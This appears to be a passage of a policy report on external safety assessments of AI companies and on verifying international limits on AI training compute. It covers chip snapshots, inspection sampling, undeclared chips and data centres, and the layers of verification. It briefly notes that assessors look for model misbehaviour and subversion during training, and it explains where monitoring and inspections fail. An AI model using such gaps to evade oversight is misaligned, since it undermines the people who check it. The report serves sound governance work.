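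The value of an assessment also depends on who chooses the evidence. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Suppose a company has 100 internal tests, five of them badly flawed, and an assessor sees 20. If the assessor picks the 20 at random, it has a 68% chance of seeing at least one flawed test. If the company picks them, the chance could be zero, and an assessor who found nothing wrong couldn't estimate how many flawed tests remained.

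Of the four levels, METR's arrangement at Anthropic most resembles AAL-2. METR has the internal access and documents that AAL-2 requires, and its ongoing presence goes beyond that level. The arrangement falls short of AAL-3, which requires the authority to examine anything, several accredited auditors, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. Apollo's pilot and METR's work at OpenAI have the depth of AAL-2 in places, but each covers only part of the company. Transluce's six-week engagement is closer to AAL-1, although Transluce will also see safety case documents, which belong to AAL-2. None of these arrangements is likely to detect deliberate concealment.

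The four assessors' pilots at OpenAI mostly widen what outsiders examine, rather than providing four layers of protection against the same failure. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour during training, so one might catch what the other misses. But if Transluce overlooks a flaw in an internal test, Goodfire is unlikely to find it because its task is different.

### What the White House accord leaves open

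Both companies connect their programmes to the 29 September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That pledge doesn't specify what makes an assessor independent or qualified, how much it must be shown, who pays, or whether anyone outside the company learns the result.

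The choice between "auditors" and "evaluators" alone makes a large difference. An evaluator might spend a week testing one model through an API and report privately to the company that paid for the work. An auditor would compare the company's practices with set criteria and sign an opinion. Both would fit the wording of the pledge, as do Anthropic's ongoing access for METR and OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce. Knowing that a company has met its commitment under the accord therefore tells a customer very little about how thorough the assessment was.

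The UK government's roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, starts with the assessors. It sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics for the profession, a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information companies should share with them. For now, the government favours certifying individual professionals over accrediting firms, because the technical standards firms would have to meet are still immature. These measures would help companies recognise competent assessors, but a voluntary code can't make a company admit an assessor or publish the assessor's findings.

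Outside assessments also lack repeatable tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If METR and Apollo defined subversion differently, a company could look safer in one report than in the other even if its models were the same.

### Depth of access and independence

An assessor who works inside a company for months learns things a visitor can't, but may also come to share its assumptions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails as a check because it isn't meaningfully independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies'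 staff. Gyges writes that METR might have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

Assessors depend on AI companies less for money than for access, which they can't buy elsewhere. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less likely to need any one company's money. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations and research. If a company ended that access after a harsh report, METR would lose much of the material for its next one.

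The May review is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. It doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened to delay a valuable product, and no such case has yet been seen in public. OpenAI's terms create a further risk because the company must approve Transluce's embedded staff. It can legitimately screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but an outsider might struggle to tell if it had rejected someone for being too critical.

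Relying on a few trusted assessors can also repeat their mistakes across companies. METR has now examined all four companies in the February pilot, so a weakness in its methods could leave the same problem undetected at each one. A second assessor who used similar methods and read the same company-selected documents would probably miss many of the same problems.

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit the number of assessors and what they see, because each assessor adds a possible way for information to be stolen. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on site with company equipment reduces this risk, and a smaller second team could review a sample of the evidence without copying it.

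On balance, deeper access is worth some loss of independence. METR could not have compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report from outside, however independent it was. The better way to protect independence is to change the terms of access. A company could guarantee access for a fixed period, regardless of the first report's findings, and let the assessor choose part of its own sample. Brundage and colleagues also propose that assessors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. In the monitor example, an assessor who was refused the computing records would have to report that it could not confirm that the monitor covers all of the model's work.

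## Verifying limits on large training runs

METR and Apollo Research can work inside AI companies because the companies let them in. Verification would be harder between two rival governments that agreed to limit AI, since each would have to assume that the other might cheat and try to hide it. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have described in some detail how states could verify compliance with one.

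The limit would probably apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of enforcing them. The four that give a numerical limit would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Compute is easier to check than data or software because the largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months.

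Suppose countries A and B agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Country A declares 100,000 AI chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100, and B's inspectors have to check that A has not used them for a larger run.

### Shavit's design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It has five main steps:

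1. The chips keep snapshots. A large model is spread over many chips, each of which holds some of its weights. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, software built into the chip copies those weights to the developer's storage. It also saves a checksum of the copied weights, called a hash, so that nobody can later substitute different ones.
2. The developer submits a record of each training run, covering the data in the order the model saw them, the settings and several intermediate versions of the model. At first it hands over only hashes of these, which commit it to one account of the run without revealing any secrets.
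3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of all chips and their owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer matches every snapshot on those chips to a training record. A snapshot without a matching record points to an undeclared run.
5. On computers that both countries trust, the inspectors repeat short parts of the run and compare the results with the record. If they match, the inspectors can check whether the run stayed within the limit.

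A refusal to cooperate would itself count against country A.

The design uses all four kinds of check. The snapshots are automated, software can read the training records and the chip directory, and people examine samples of the chips and the training.

The last step is the least developed. Repeating a calculation on AI chips gives slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to allow some difference, and nobody has proved that a false record could not pass. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Accurate records can also fail the comparison. If one in 1,000 did, inspectors who repeated 10,000 parts of training runs would have to resolve about ten unfounded suspicions about rival states.

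### How many chips to inspect

If 2% of A's chips hold traces of an undeclared run, the sampling formula from the hiring example gives the number that B has to inspect:

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 95%

So inspecting 149 randomly chosen chips gives B a 95% chance of finding at least one with a trace. Inspecting 149 would also be enough in a country with a million chips if 2% of them held traces. But if the run used 2,000 chips in each country, the share in the larger one would be only 0.2%, and B would need to inspect about 1,500.

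Some chips that took part will have no snapshot. If each chip saves one every ten days on average, about 5% will save none in a 30-day period. If 2% of A's chips took part, about 1.9% would hold traces, and the sample would have to grow from 149 to 157 chips.

A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a breach, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's calculation therefore covers runs of at least twice the limit. To catch smaller breaches, or a run before it reaches the limit, inspectors would have to search for smaller runs, which takes more inspections.

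Shavit also estimated the number of inspections needed worldwide. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten now count 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

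### When chips are missing from the inventory

The 95% chance of detection applies only to chips on the list. Suppose 2,000 chips took part in the run, but 1,000 are missing from A's declaration. The other 1,000 make up about 1% of the 99,000 listed chips, so B has only a 78% chance of finding one in a sample of 149. B could restore the 95% chance by inspecting 296 chips. If all 2,000 are missing, B would find none of them even by inspecting every chip on the list.

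Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know who owns a chip don't always know where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips.

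Satellites can help find large data centres. In one test, software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all the smaller ones, though the sample of those was very small. Intelligence agencies may do better, but concealment would make even the larger sites harder to find.

Satellites are much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one, because 10,000 H100s running at perfect efficiency could complete 10²⁵ operations in 12 days but would need more than three years for 10²⁷. Real training is less efficient and takes longer.

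New chips are easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms make the memory they use. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them to their owners, but they would still have to find the chips sold before the agreement, some of which lack the security features that Shavit's snapshots need.

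### Six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a broader system. It has to answer four questions:

- Did the country describe its declared computing truthfully?
- Did that computing comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do undeclared work?
- Are there undeclared data centres?

A country that means to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations under each of the first three questions but only 40% under the fourth, the system's real detection rate is about 40%. The bank's problem is different because its chatbot doesn't choose to make its mistakes where the AI judge is weakest.

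Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it rests on | How ready it is | Failure it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Limited versions exist, but strong ones may need new chips | Flawed or compromised hardware, as with taps and sensors |
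| Network taps | Added devices that log a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned equipment | Imprecise inference from outside the chip, as with sensors |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, plus trusted computers that repeat some of the declared work | Important technical problems remain unsolved | Small undeclared uses within the margin of error, as with weaker taps |
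| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who know of a violation and are willing to report it | States could start soon, but the success rate is unknown | Too few people who know, as with interviews and intelligence |
| Interviews with staff | The difficulty of keeping many people to the same false account | States could start soon, but the success rate is unknown | Loyalty or fear among staff, as with whistleblowers |
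| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Agencies already do this work | Strict secrecy within a small group, as with the other two layers based on people |

The paper calls the six layers largely independent. It is convincing that the three technical layers are independent of the three based on people, since a hardware flaw wouldn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation. Independence within each group is less convincing. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, the six together would miss 1.6%. If the technical layers always failed together, and so did the three based on people, they would miss 25%.

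The two groups can also protect each other. Someone who secretly altered a chip's design would probably need help from colleagues at the manufacturer, any of whom might report it. In turn, security features and sensors could catch a violation that only a few people knew about.

The layers based on people are stronger when more people know about a training run. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft staff, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken as AI does more of the work of building AI, though people would still run the organisations and maintain the data centres.

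They also identify 15 weaker supplements, including satellite images, security cameras and financial audits. None would be enough alone, but evading one may involve more people or leave other evidence.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has combined such layers for decades. Countries keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens between visits. Random inspections make it risky to move material and return it before the next scheduled visit. Inspectors also check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes.

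AI verification could copy much of the nuclear safeguards system. The chip directory would serve as the accounts, tamper-evident enclosures as the seals, and inspectors could sample chips as they now sample nuclear material. Shavit points out that the underlying problem is similar, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or a bomb.

Nuclear history also shows the danger of an incomplete inventory. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected the material Iraq had declared. The programme's discovery led to broader inspection powers, but the IAEA still often learns of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues.

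The comparison with nuclear safeguards is limited in several ways. Inspectors can detect traces of nuclear material with a swab, but a chip without a log may show no sign of what it computed last month. If someone removes uranium from a store, the accounts no longer balance, whereas someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls.

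The politics also differ. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to cover the strongest AI powers. That would make it more like the arms treaties under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles. Those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build one, but an AI inspector may need evidence about the model itself, which is what its owner most wants to protect.

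### Progress in 2026

Much of this year's technical work concerns data centres that a country has already declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. These records could provide evidence on the first and third of Baker and colleagues' questions, but the paper does not cover undeclared chips. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group.

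Other proposals begin with companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies report how much compute they use for research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how companies could log each job for this purpose. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

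A 6% error is small enough for checking some claims but not others. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of compute it spends on making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and an error of six points wouldn't hide a cut that large. But 6% of a million chips is 60,000. If these were H100s, they could complete 10²⁵ operations in about two days at perfect efficiency, so the same error would be far too large to check a ban on single runs of that size.

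Researchers also disagree about what to verify. One option is to ban training and check only that chips are running approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this alone. Checking limits on training is harder but would allow some training to continue.

Political progress consists mostly of proposals. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. However, McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, judged that none of Amodei's three proposed steps would slow it much on its own. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examined how the two countries could turn shared safety goals into claims that each can check. They conclude that the methods for checking them vary in maturity and need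 more research and testing.

A treaty signed now might have to ban more than governments intended. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The writer is not an expert, but the reasoning is sound, because inspectors can confirm that a known data centre has no power much more easily than they can confirm what its chips are computing. Better verification tools would allow permitted work to continue.

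### Secrecy, cost and falling compute needs

Disputes over inspections have limited arms agreements before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a nuclear test ban differed only on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance.

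AI companies and governments would fear theft of their models, data and code, so Shavit's design keeps the full training record inside a group of computers with no outside connection. Inspectors learn little more than whether the record passed. Both sides would have to trust those computers, and Shavit expects them to be hard to maintain. A pilot by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined has tested confidential safety evaluations. It shows that part of the idea can work between cooperating parties, though doing the same between rival states would be much harder.

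Verification methods vary widely in cost. Saving snapshots of a model during training briefly pauses the chips, each snapshot of a large model can take terabytes of storage, and repeating parts of the training uses more compute. Shavit thinks developers would accept an extra 1% on their training costs far more readily than 20%. Precise sensors might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. If existing chips proved impossible to secure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, one of the main lines of research on verification hardware received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

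Falling compute needs are the most serious of these objections, because more money or better confidentiality wouldn't solve the problem. As training methods improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models, so governments would have to keep lowering it, which would require more inspections. With ten million H100s in the world, Shavit's method needs about 6,000 inspections a year to catch a run of 10²⁶ operations, and 2.4 million to catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, since smaller ones are harder to find however well inspectors monitor the rest.

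Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't keep a given capability out of reach forever. They would use it to watch the newest and largest models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same capabilities using fewer chips.
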